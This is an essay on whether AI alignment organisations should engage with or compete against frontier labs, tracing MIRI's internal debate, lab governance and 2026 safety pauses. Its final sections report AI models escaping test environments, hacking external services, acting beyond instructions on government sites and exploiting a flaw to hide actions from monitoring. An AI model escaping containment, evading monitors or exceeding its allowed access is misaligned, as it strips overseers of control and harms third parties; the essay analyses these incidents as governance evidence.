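# Whether AI alignment organisations should engage with frontier developers or compete with them

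## The disagreement and what it turns on

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and keeping them from causing catastrophe. This is difficult because engineers train modern AI models rather than writing out their behaviour as rules. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model does well on a huge range of examples and tasks, but a model that does well in training may still have picked up aims that nobody wanted. Such aims are mostly a nuisance in a chatbot, but many alignment researchers think that in a system more capable than the people overseeing it, they could lead to humanity losing control of its future or dying out.

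Specialists disagree about how likely this is. Robert Wiblin, who interviews researchers for a podcast, reports that most people working on AI safety expect AI to end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's unless someone makes a massive effort to prevent it. His guest Rohin Shah, the head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, does not think anyone has a compelling argument that this happens by default. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person.)

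A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Much of their work is capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, as opposed to research that makes them safer. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, in 2023.

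The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is one of the oldest alignment organisations (those whose main purpose is to make advanced AI safe). It dates back to 2000 and in its early years hosted conferences called the Singularity Summits (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it and remains its best-known thinker. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the labs' explicit goal is superintelligence, by which he means AI that is better than any human at every cognitive task, and probably better than all humans combined.

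An organisation like MIRI can respond to a company like DeepMind in two broad ways. It can engage with the lab by persuading its people, advising them, joining them or evaluating their work. Or it can compete by building advanced AI in-house, to develop it first or at least to have some influence over rivals from a leading position. People at MIRI argued about this choice in the 2010s, and a version of the argument became public in 2021.

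### What Taylor, Yudkowsky and Soares remember

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. Her LessWrong post *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021) is mostly about her time there and a mental health crisis that followed, but one paragraph concerns DeepMind. Taylor writes that she raised the possibility of convincing people at DeepMind to care about alignment, and that MIRI leaders, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then the executive director, told her this was overly naive. She remembers them saying that DeepMind would not stop dangerous research even if given good reasons, and that it was therefore reasonable to develop precursors to AGI in-house and compete with DeepMind to build AGI first. She took this as an instruction to regard people at other AI organisations as "intractably wrong".

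A reader commented that this seemed odd, given how open Hassabis and Legg had been to arguments about alignment. Yudkowsky replied that he did not remember telling Taylor that DeepMind would not stop. He said this was not strong evidence, since he remembers events in his own life poorly, but the remark also did not sound like him. He considered Hassabis "more clueful than many", though the two did not quite agree.

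Yudkowsky suggested three things that someone might really have said. The first was that Hassabis might be unable to stop Google's chief executive from making an AGI more powerful, even if Hassabis thought it a bad idea. The second was that DeepMind had recruited many people who would protest strongly if it published less, because of their career incentives and what they had understood when they joined. The third, which he stated loosely and called the "Law of Continued Failure", was that DeepMind already had strong reasons not to advance the field, so there was little reason to expect stronger ones to help.

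He was quite open about competing, and wrote that he had said throughout his career that he would develop AGI precursors in-house if he could. This looked less hopeful in 2020 than in 2010, because of the direction machine learning had taken and because AGI generally seemed nearer. He rejected outright the phrase about people being intractably wrong. He complained that readers would think he had said it explicitly, while Taylor could always defend it as an implication of other things he had said.

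Taylor replied that the conversation took place in a living room at a research retreat, with Yudkowsky, Soares, herself and probably Andrew Critch and Ryan Carey present. She argued for convincing DeepMind's people, while others said that this was naive and that competing was the better approach. She believed Soares had relayed a remark by Hassabis that he could not stop DeepMind's researchers from publishing dangerous AI work even if he tried. She wrote that DeepMind as a whole therefore might not listen to reason even if Hassabis would.

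Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if Critch or Carey confirmed that this had happened. But he thought a nuanced general discussion at a retreat, with people from outside MIRI present, was very different from what the post suggested. Taylor replied that Critch and Carey were MIRI people at the time.

The surviving records mostly support her account of that detail. *Ryan Carey CV* lists an assistant research fellowship at MIRI in 2016–2017 and an internship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in the same years. MIRI's March 2017 newsletter calls Critch a MIRI research fellow, though he had just begun a two-year stint at an AI research centre at Berkeley. The records also help to date the retreat, for which neither Taylor nor Yudkowsky gives a year. Taylor left in June 2017, and MIRI announced her departure in its mid-year update. If Carey was on staff at the time, the conversation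 took place between the start of 2016 and June 2017, so everyone was recalling it four and a half to six years later.

Soares disputed Taylor's account separately. He endorsed talking to the leadership of the leading labs, had done so before and expected to continue. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) provides limited support for this, reporting that he was on a technical safety panel with representatives of DeepMind and OpenAI, at a conference within or close to the period when the retreat must have happened. Soares did not recall recommending competition. He remembered saying that MIRI would have better luck "solving alignment first and persuading second", because people at the labs would respond more readily to a working solution than to a request to give up public capabilities research.

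In response, Taylor added a note to her post recording his explanation that persuasion might take too long, though she remembered him calling it intractable. She pointed out that a written argument can reach many people at once. She also questioned whether his alternative was really different from competing. She recalled that MIRI at the time counted some capabilities research as part of alignment research, so finishing an alignment solution before DeepMind finished AGI would have been a kind of race.

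All of this is contested recollection. The remark attributed to Hassabis is the weakest part, because it is Taylor's memory of Soares's report of what Hassabis had said, and it is poor evidence about how DeepMind worked. The exchange is better evidence of what MIRI's leaders believed, because on some points Yudkowsky and Soares confirm the substance while rejecting Taylor's wording. Soares did not expect any leading lab to slow down or stop soon enough, and Yudkowsky would have competed if he could. Neither accepts that people at the labs were impossible to reason with, and both kept reasoning with some of them. For example, in late 2021, around the time of Taylor's post, Shah and Yudkowsky argued at length in a published series of conversations, with Soares adding comments.

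### The argument in four claims

Taylor's short version, in which DeepMind would not stop and MIRI should therefore compete, runs several separate claims together. With the reasons that Yudkowsky and Soares gave in their replies, it comes apart like this:

1. DeepMind's leaders cannot be convinced to stop dangerous research.
2. Leaders who were convinced could not make the organisation stop.
3. If DeepMind did stop, other labs would continue, so the stop would not help.
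4. Therefore an alignment organisation should build advanced AI itself.

Any one of the first three objections, if true, is enough to defeat a plan to prevent catastrophe by persuading DeepMind to stop. If, for illustration, there were an even chance of convincing the leaders, an even chance that convinced leaders could stop the work, and an even chance that stopping would make a difference, the plan would succeed one time in eight. Engagement can also aim for less than a full stop, such as more safety research or less publication of dangerous results, and this calculation doesn't cover those aims.

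The claim that the leaders cannot be convinced has the least support in the exchange. Yudkowsky did not make it. He thought well of Hassabis and better of Legg, though he doubted that Legg was in charge. Another commenter quoted a proposal Legg had written just before starting DeepMind, for a parent organisation that would back several promising AGI teams and develop general safety ideas in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the organisation would shift its focus to making that team's design as safe as possible.

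But a leader can be convinced that AI might be catastrophic without being convinced that his own lab should stop. DeepMind itself has since published on misalignment. In a comparison that Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, imagined Ford announcing that its cars might one day decide to run over crowds of people, and then describing this as a long-term research challenge. Ford in this example accepts the danger and keeps making faster cars. Yudkowsky's remark about continued failure fits this case, because the lab already has the reasons and a lack of them isn't what keeps it going.

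### Persuading people and changing an organisation

The second claim is about what that something might be, and a commenter in the thread stated it most clearly. The commenter argued that the people at DeepMind are not necessarily intractably wrong, even if the organisation would not stop when given good reasons. People who came to care enough about alignment might tend to lose influence over the company's direction, or never gain it. The commenter claimed no knowledge of DeepMind in particular and was making a point about organisations in general.

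Suppose a senior researcher is convinced by the argument and starts asking for delays and fewer papers. Colleagues who want to publish find her obstructive, the next large project goes to someone keener, and perhaps she resigns. After this has happened a few times, many of the lab's current or former staff have been persuaded, but those who set its direction are mostly people the argument never reached. The research can therefore continue even if any individual there could be persuaded.

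Yudkowsky guesses that Google's chief executive might overrule Hassabis, and that Hassabis also faces pressure from DeepMind researchers who joined expecting to publish. If that is right, the first claim can be false while the second is true, because Hassabis could listen and agree but be unable to do what he agreed to. His being reasonable therefore doesn't answer the worry. Having many sympathetic employees doesn't settle the matter either, although Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reports that 1,224 of them, across the frontier labs, signed a call for the ability to pace AI development.

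Taylor's side had a good reply that nobody in the thread quite made. She proposed convincing "DeepMind people", which includes more people than Hassabis. If the obstacle is that researchers would revolt against restrictions on publishing, then each researcher who is persuaded makes the revolt smaller. But persuading researchers does much less against an order from Google's chief executive, and it takes time, which was Soares's objection. Time seemed to be running short. In an earlier post, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), Taylor recalls hearing in early 2017 that a prominent researcher was convincing people that human-level AGI was five to fifteen years away, and says that MIRI's leaders also came to expect it sooner.

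### From "they will not stop" to "compete"

Soares described the labs as stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no party does better by changing course alone. This is the reason for thinking that a stop by one lab would not help. Two labs might both prefer that neither race, yet each may prefer racing to stopping while the other races, because the lab that stops loses its lead and the danger arrives anyway. Soares concluded that the labs were making an understandable mistake, one that did not require "unusual levels of bad faith". How much a stop by one lab would help depends on the size of its lead. Stopping would delay the danger by up to two years if the lab were two years ahead of everyone else, but by very little if it were two months ahead.

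Even if all three claims hold and talking to DeepMind will not prevent a catastrophe, it does not follow that an alignment organisation should compete. That conclusion also requires that the competitor could succeed and that it would be safer than the labs it was trying to beat.

Yudkowsky himself thought the in-house route was getting less hopeful. Shorter timelines leave less time to persuade frontier developers, but they also leave less time for a small non-profit to overtake Google.

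Safety is harder, because the reasons for giving up on DeepMind also apply to a new competitor. If leaders who are convinced of the risks cannot steer an organisation full of ambitious researchers and answerable to a powerful owner, a new organisation founded by such leaders may drift in the same way once it has hired the researchers and taken the money. The founders' one advantage is that they can choose staff who accept secrecy from the start, whereas Hassabis, as Yudkowsky described him, would have had to impose it on people who had joined expecting to publish.

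Other labs would also keep going if a careful lab finished first. So if DeepMind stopping would not help because others would continue, a careful lab finishing first would not help either, unless it could use its lead to make the others stop or become safe. Until then, it is another lab in the race, and its discoveries may speed up the rest. *What just happened?*, an essay on the alignment community's record, argues that the community has already helped the three leading AGI companies push hard towards AGI in the name of safety.

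Soares's preferred plan was to solve alignment and then bring the labs a solution, which doesn't require persuading DeepMind to stop or beating it. The plan does require someone at the lab who wants to adopt the solution and has the authority to make colleagues use it, even if it slows them down.

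## Finding out who in a lab could stop its research

A frontier developer makes a new model in a training run, a computation that runs on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Many people can interrupt a run, and engineers routinely do so to fix faults. An alignment organisation needs to know who could end a run because it looked dangerous, even if colleagues wanted it finished, and who could then restart it.

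One way to find out who could stop a lab's research is to follow a single decision upwards, such as suspending work on the next flagship model for six months. The person who runs model development could give the order, but their boss could cancel it. The boss answers to a board, which answers to whoever holds the shareholders' votes. Two other kinds of power don't appear on the organisation chart. Whoever allocates chips and money can withhold them from a project without forbidding it. Researchers can also protest or leave, which matters because few people know how to train the best models.

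At Google DeepMind in late 2026, the order to stop research would come from Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab day to day. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, could overrule him. Alphabet's board could overrule Pichai, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes that elect the board. Hassabis, who was at the centre of the argument at MIRI, is no longer in this chain of command. Between 2013 and 2021 he and his co-founders tried to keep some independent control over DeepMind's most powerful technology, and their experience is good evidence of how much a persuaded founder can do.

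### A board to control AGI

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating DeepMind's sale to Google. He wanted Google's money and computers without giving up control. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article that drew on 25 sources, Hodson reported that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The agreement gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created. One source said that all three founders sat on the board, and another said that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about it. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Suleyman was the founder most eager to press Google for such a board.

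The public learned of the board through a leak. The Oxford Martin School noted that DeepMind still refused, three years after the sale, to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever met.

This was a real achievement for founders who already worried about AGI, and they got it before they sold, when they had the most leverage. But the contract as Hodson describes it applied to AGI, so somebody would have to decide that a particular system counted, and a lab can train many increasingly capable precursors before everyone agrees that one does. Control over a finished technology is also different from the authority to halt the training of the next model. Because the board worked in secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether it would restrain anyone.

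Hassabis had informal protection too. Hodson describes staff who felt more loyalty to him than to Google, favourable publicity, and a sympathiser in Page, then Alphabet's chief executive. But DeepMind's finances weakened his position. It lost £282 million in 2017, when it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million and spent £200 million on staff. Pichai replaced Page at the end of 2019, and he wasn't bound by any understanding Page had with Hassabis.

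DeepMind's health division had already shown how oversight could fail. Suleyman had set up an Independent Review Panel because the division used hospital patients' records. The panel could criticise DeepMind in public but had no vote on who owned the division. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 over concerns that the panel was just for show, though its chair, Julian Huppert, defended it as unusually radical governance. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the division, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice.

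### The attempt to win independence, and the merger

DeepMind's managers meanwhile negotiated with Google for years over a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The founders had suggested, among other ideas, a structure used by non-profit groups, because they thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over. An ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The Verge identified this board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council and noted that the Journal's report left the status of the original board unclear.

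The founders had reached this conclusion themselves and worked towards it for years, but Google still refused. That fits Yudkowsky's guess that Google's chief executive could overrule Hassabis, but doesn't prove it. A company may refuse to give up a valuable subsidiary and still defer to the subsidiary's head when he calls one model too dangerous to train. None of this reporting describes Hassabis asking Google not to train a model because it was too dangerous, or Google refusing such a request.

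Two years later, in April 2023, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain to speed up Google's AI work, and made Hassabis chief executive of the much larger organisation. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had caught Google off guard, and Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Convincing Hassabis now mattered more, since he led nearly all of Google's work on frontier models, but Google had given him the job to catch up with OpenAI.

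He doesn't seem to have been reluctant. About five months after ChatGPT took off, he told Mallaby, "This is wartime", according to *Book review*. This makes the first two claims in the argument hard for outsiders to tell apart, because a leader will keep going whether he can't slow his lab down or doesn't want to.

DeepMind is also tied to Google financially. *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (Axios, 2026) describes a cash-rich parent company as the one thing that OpenAI and Anthropic still lack. DeepMind doesn't need to raise money from outside investors, but it relies on a single company to pay for its chips.

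### Hassabis becomes chair

On 5 August 2026 Alphabet announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. A spokesperson told Cai, in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, that he would study the effects of AGI on society and have few direct reports. Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive. He is responsible for the Gemini models, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, according to Business Today (2026).

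People disagree about how much this changed. The Information thought it changed little, because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab day to day. An engineer told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Other engineers saw a loss of independence from Google. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. If The Information is right, anyone who spent 2025 building a relationship with Hassabis because they thought he could halt Gemini chose the wrong person, and could not have known this from his title.

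Hassabis had some power to hold things back while he ran the lab. People who had worked with him told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money and worked against projects that could have earned Alphabet more or improved its position in the AI race. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. Cai also reports that leaders of Google's cloud division welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment as good for commercial work. Alphabet did not say what prompted the change, and Hassabis said it was the closeness of AGI, so calling it a punishment for caution would be a guess.

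He is still worth talking to, because he can reach Pichai, governments and the press, and has made proposals for slowing the whole industry. But an organisation that convinces him now would still need him to convince Pichai or Kavukcuoglu.

### Could DeepMind hold back its own papers?

Taylor's account of the retreat and Yudkowsky's reply both suggested that DeepMind's researchers would resist limits on publishing. A lab that can't withhold a paper is unlikely to be able to halt a training run, which is a far bigger step.

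DeepMind's management was able to stop its researchers from publishing papers. Hodson found that by 2019 researchers were already complaining about the layers of internal approval needed to submit a paper. At the time, DeepMind's reason was that it did not want to scare the public with the prospect of AGI. In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported much tighter rules, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The rules included a tougher review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Management blocked other papers altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* traces the new policy to the 2023 merger. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing research.

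The researchers did protest. One told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing was a "career killer", and some left over it. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff. In the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki thinks the publication rules may have contributed. Current and former staff gave other reasons, including rivals' pay, low morale and the chance of shares in companies about to go public. Yudkowsky was right to expect anger, but it did not make DeepMind drop the rules, and the company was still hiring more people than it lost.

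Commercial advantage explains the 2025 rules much better than safety does. The scientists said the aim was to protect the company's edge. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that management held back work showing Google's models performing worse than rivals', as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A policy designed for safety would do nearly the opposite, withholding methods for making models more capable and publishing models' flaws, perhaps after giving the developer time to fix them. The two policies overlap when a commercially valuable technique also makes models more capable. In those cases, the embargo does deny rivals some help for about six months.

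This doesn't prove that Hassabis could have imposed similar limits in 2016 for safety alone. Researchers who disliked them then could have moved to a lab that published freely. By January 2026, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, companies were generally keeping back research they might once have shared. Google also had its own reason to back restrictions by 2025. An organisation that wants a lab to publish less will probably do better where secrecy also suits the owner, and will probably meet much more resistance where the safe choice costs money.

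### What objecting staff can do

Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's safety team, tried most of the internal routes in 2026, though he wanted to limit military use of Google's models, not stop their training. The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept contracts that allowed any lawful use of their models. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes in detail how he tried to keep Google from agreeing to terms that left room for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

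Turner judged that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit but might listen to ten who would be hard to replace, or even to one. His candidate was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. A petition urging Dean to do everything in his power to stop such a deal collected about 250 signatures in a day or two. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. According to Turner, it sat there until Google signed a deal, after which he resigned.

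Turner warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations, and his account doesn't make clear what Hassabis thought of the proposal. Still, it shows that the head of the lab received a worked-out alternative and forwarded it to another department, either because the decision was not his or because he preferred not to make it.

Collective action achieved little more. More than 580 of Google's 180,000-plus employees signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. A group in London began a union drive in May 2026. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through a conciliation service. Dean left in August to start a company, and told the New York Times that working outside a public company lets a team make choices that are not in its purest financial interest.

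### OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's directors once had the formal independence that DeepMind's founders wanted. A non-profit controlled the company, and its board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were to leave the board.

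A law firm's later review concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not driven the dismissal, so the episode was not an attempt to stop dangerous research. A board that did attempt this would face the same obstacles, because the lab's employees could take their knowledge to a company with plenty of chips, and many would have a large financial stake in the work continuing. The board might do better if it could show people evidence of danger, since the directors in 2023 explained very little. The case contrasts with Google's. Staff overturned the dismissal when nearly all of them threatened to leave together and a rich company was ready to hire them, and they were fighting to keep the existing leadership. Organising the same threat in favour of stopping research would be much harder.

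Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was one of the directors who voted against Altman. He also co-led a team set up in 2023 to work on controlling AI far smarter than people. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, but a 2024 report by Kahn, listed in the bibliography *‘AI safety’ tag*, cites sources who said OpenAI never delivered it. So even a co-founder who believed in the work and sat on the board apparently could not get the computing power his team was promised.

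Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them. The Safety and Security Committee, which began in 2024 as an advisory committee of the board, now belongs to the foundation and can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. Halting a release does not stop training, though, and a model kept inside the company can still do research there or escape its controls. The foundation and the company also share most of their directors, so in a dispute the foundation's board would mostly be overruling its own members.

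Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors, and the number of seats they can fill has grown in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees cannot order anyone to stop a training run, so they would have to choose directors willing to tell the chief executive to stop it, or to replace him. A large enough supermajority of the other shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

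It is hard to know how the trust would work in a real dispute. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) called Hassabis's move the biggest overhaul of AI executives since Altman's brief removal, and Anthropic has had no comparable public fight. On paper the trust is better placed than OpenAI's old board because its members have no jobs or shares to lose, but it would still need staff to stay and suppliers to keep providing chips.

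Some of the power over Anthropic lies outside the company. In June 2026 the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. According to Sherwood News, The Wall Street Journal reported that discussions between officials and the chief executive of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had prompted the order. The order covered the use of finished models but not training.

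### Questions to ask about a particular executive

An alignment organisation has limited time and few introductions. Before it spends them on one person at a lab, it should be able to answer these questions:

1. What exactly should this person do? Delaying a paper, refusing a contract, blocking a release and ending a training run may each need a different person's approval.
2. Who actually runs the work now? Recent staff are a better guide than job titles, and the answer may be a deputy few outsiders have heard of.
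3. Who could reverse the decision, and has the executive ever refused that person something expensive and kept the job?
4. Who pays for the chips, and could that company or investor withdraw them or offer them to a breakaway group?
5. Would the few researchers whom the lab can't easily replace support a halt? If they would leave for a competitor, the work may simply continue there. A quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, by Zeki's count.
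6. If the executive relies on a contract, a board or a trust, what event brings its powers into force, who can amend them, and can outsiders read the text?
7. How long will this person be in the post? In the summer of 2026 alone, Google lost Dean and two other leaders of the Gemini project, and Hassabis gave up daily control. An organisation that had won over any of them might have had only months to benefit, unless it had also persuaded their likely successors.

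## Checking whether labs stop when they have reason to

The people at MIRI who argued about DeepMind had to guess whether a lab would stop, because they had almost no record to go on. There is more evidence now. In 2026 OpenAI twice halted part of its training for safety reasons. Anthropic paused some of its own training that summer, and in November it announced that it had put off its next big training run by at least six weeks. All of these were unilateral slowdowns, in which one company slows down regardless of what its rivals do. There is no documented halt of this kind at Google DeepMind.

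### The rules the companies wrote for themselves

A stop condition is a published rule that a developer will halt training or release if a model reaches a stated level of danger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that includes something similar.

| Company | Trigger | Required action | Who decides | If rivals press on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model in development reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability | Put safeguards in place during development, even if the company never releases the model | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk |
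| Anthropic | Leaders think that catastrophe is a significant risk and that the company has a significant lead | Delay development and release | The chief executive and a designated safety officer | The duty to delay ends when the lead does |
| Google DeepMind | Tests show a model coming close to a "critical capability level" | Draw up a response plan, which may include a hold on release or development | Internal safety and compliance councils | Adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

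OpenAI's rule is the most definite. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company cannot release a model at the High level until it has dealt with the risks. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

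But the rule calls for safeguards, so a halt only has to last until they are in place. OpenAI's leaders decide when the safeguards are good enough, and they can reject the internal group's advice. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Its remaining commitment is the narrower one in the table.

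Soares had given much the same reason for doubting that any leading lab would stop, and now a lab was using it to explain why it would no longer promise to stop. The reasoning is sound, though incomplete. If the most careful developer drops out, the remaining frontier developers are less careful on average, and they set the standard that customers and governments get used to.

However, a promise with this exception is weakest in a close race, when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. All three companies have such an exception, so each could relax its rule by citing the other two, even if none of them wanted to. OpenAI's version is the hardest to abuse, because the company must announce when it uses the exception. Anthropic's depends on how far ahead its leaders think they are, which outsiders can't easily check when the best models are unreleased.

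Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to the least. Putting development on hold is only one option, even when a model is close to a critical capability level and the available protections look inadequate.

### OpenAI in August

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let the work resume in stages.

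OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then announced a larger slowdown on 18 August. "Pacing" is the industry's word for slowing capability gains, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks by trial and error and earns rewards for success. OpenAI was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that its models were behaving as intended.

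By then it had another reason for caution. On 6 August it had concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

This is the clearest case of a company acting on a written stop condition. To its credit, OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the line, since tests of dangerous capabilities often leave room for doubt. But it paused only the parts of Astra's development that lacked protection, while some training and evaluation that already met the new requirements continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, understood the framework as a broader commitment to pause a model's development at the Critical level.

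OpenAI reported that the slowdown caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, and estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. According to Forlini, other research and work on customer products continued as before, and this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

OpenAI later said that it had resumed training its most advanced models, but it is unclear whether it ever carried out the large run, at the planned size or at all. Astra's release date is also uncertain. A UK government spokesperson told ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) that the country's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release. The test therefore took place around the start of September, and the release probably followed soon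 after. So within about a month, a model that OpenAI thought might be Critical was close to release.

A month may have been enough if the new safeguards were good. But when OpenAI announced them, it had not yet published a full technical account of the Hugging Face incident, and Forlini thought it was hard to tell without one whether the safeguards were adequate.

### OpenAI in September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model got limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to prevent it. OpenAI responded by stopping training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This stop was broader than the one in August.

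Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, so the halt lasted 11 days if it began on the day of the escape. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) said the decision came hours after a separate disclosure, on 25 September, that OpenAI agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. That would make the halt about six days long. Condon's headline links the halt to those searches, but OpenAI's incident report links it to the escape, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) points out.

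The escape also reflects badly on the August pause. OpenAI spent those two weeks strengthening its research environments, but that was not long enough to secure them, and it restarted training anyway. On 18 August it described new controls that should have kept a single compromised system from opening a path to the internet, though it had only started to introduce some of its new requirements. About a month later, a configuration error was enough to let a model out. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's kill switch also failed.

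OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training into offline environments during the September halt and had its strongest models look for ways out of them. The models found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed.

OpenAI had promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and it expected to have to pause again. But OpenAI itself decided when it was confident enough, and it announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

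The day before that announcement, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published the results of a pilot review they had done earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters noted that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

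### Anthropic's pauses

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented this as a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

Anthropic had paused some work too. On 31 August it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. (An environment is a set of tasks for a model to practise on, along with the software it works in.) It had also paused cybersecurity tests of those models.

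Two sets of incidents prompted this. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that one of those models, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests.

Going by these dates, some of Anthropic's training was probably suspended on 14 August, the day it said it had no need to pause. The statement doesn't strictly contradict this, because the company had suspended certain environments, not the training of a whole model. But anyone who relied on the statement would have got the wrong idea of what was happening inside the company.

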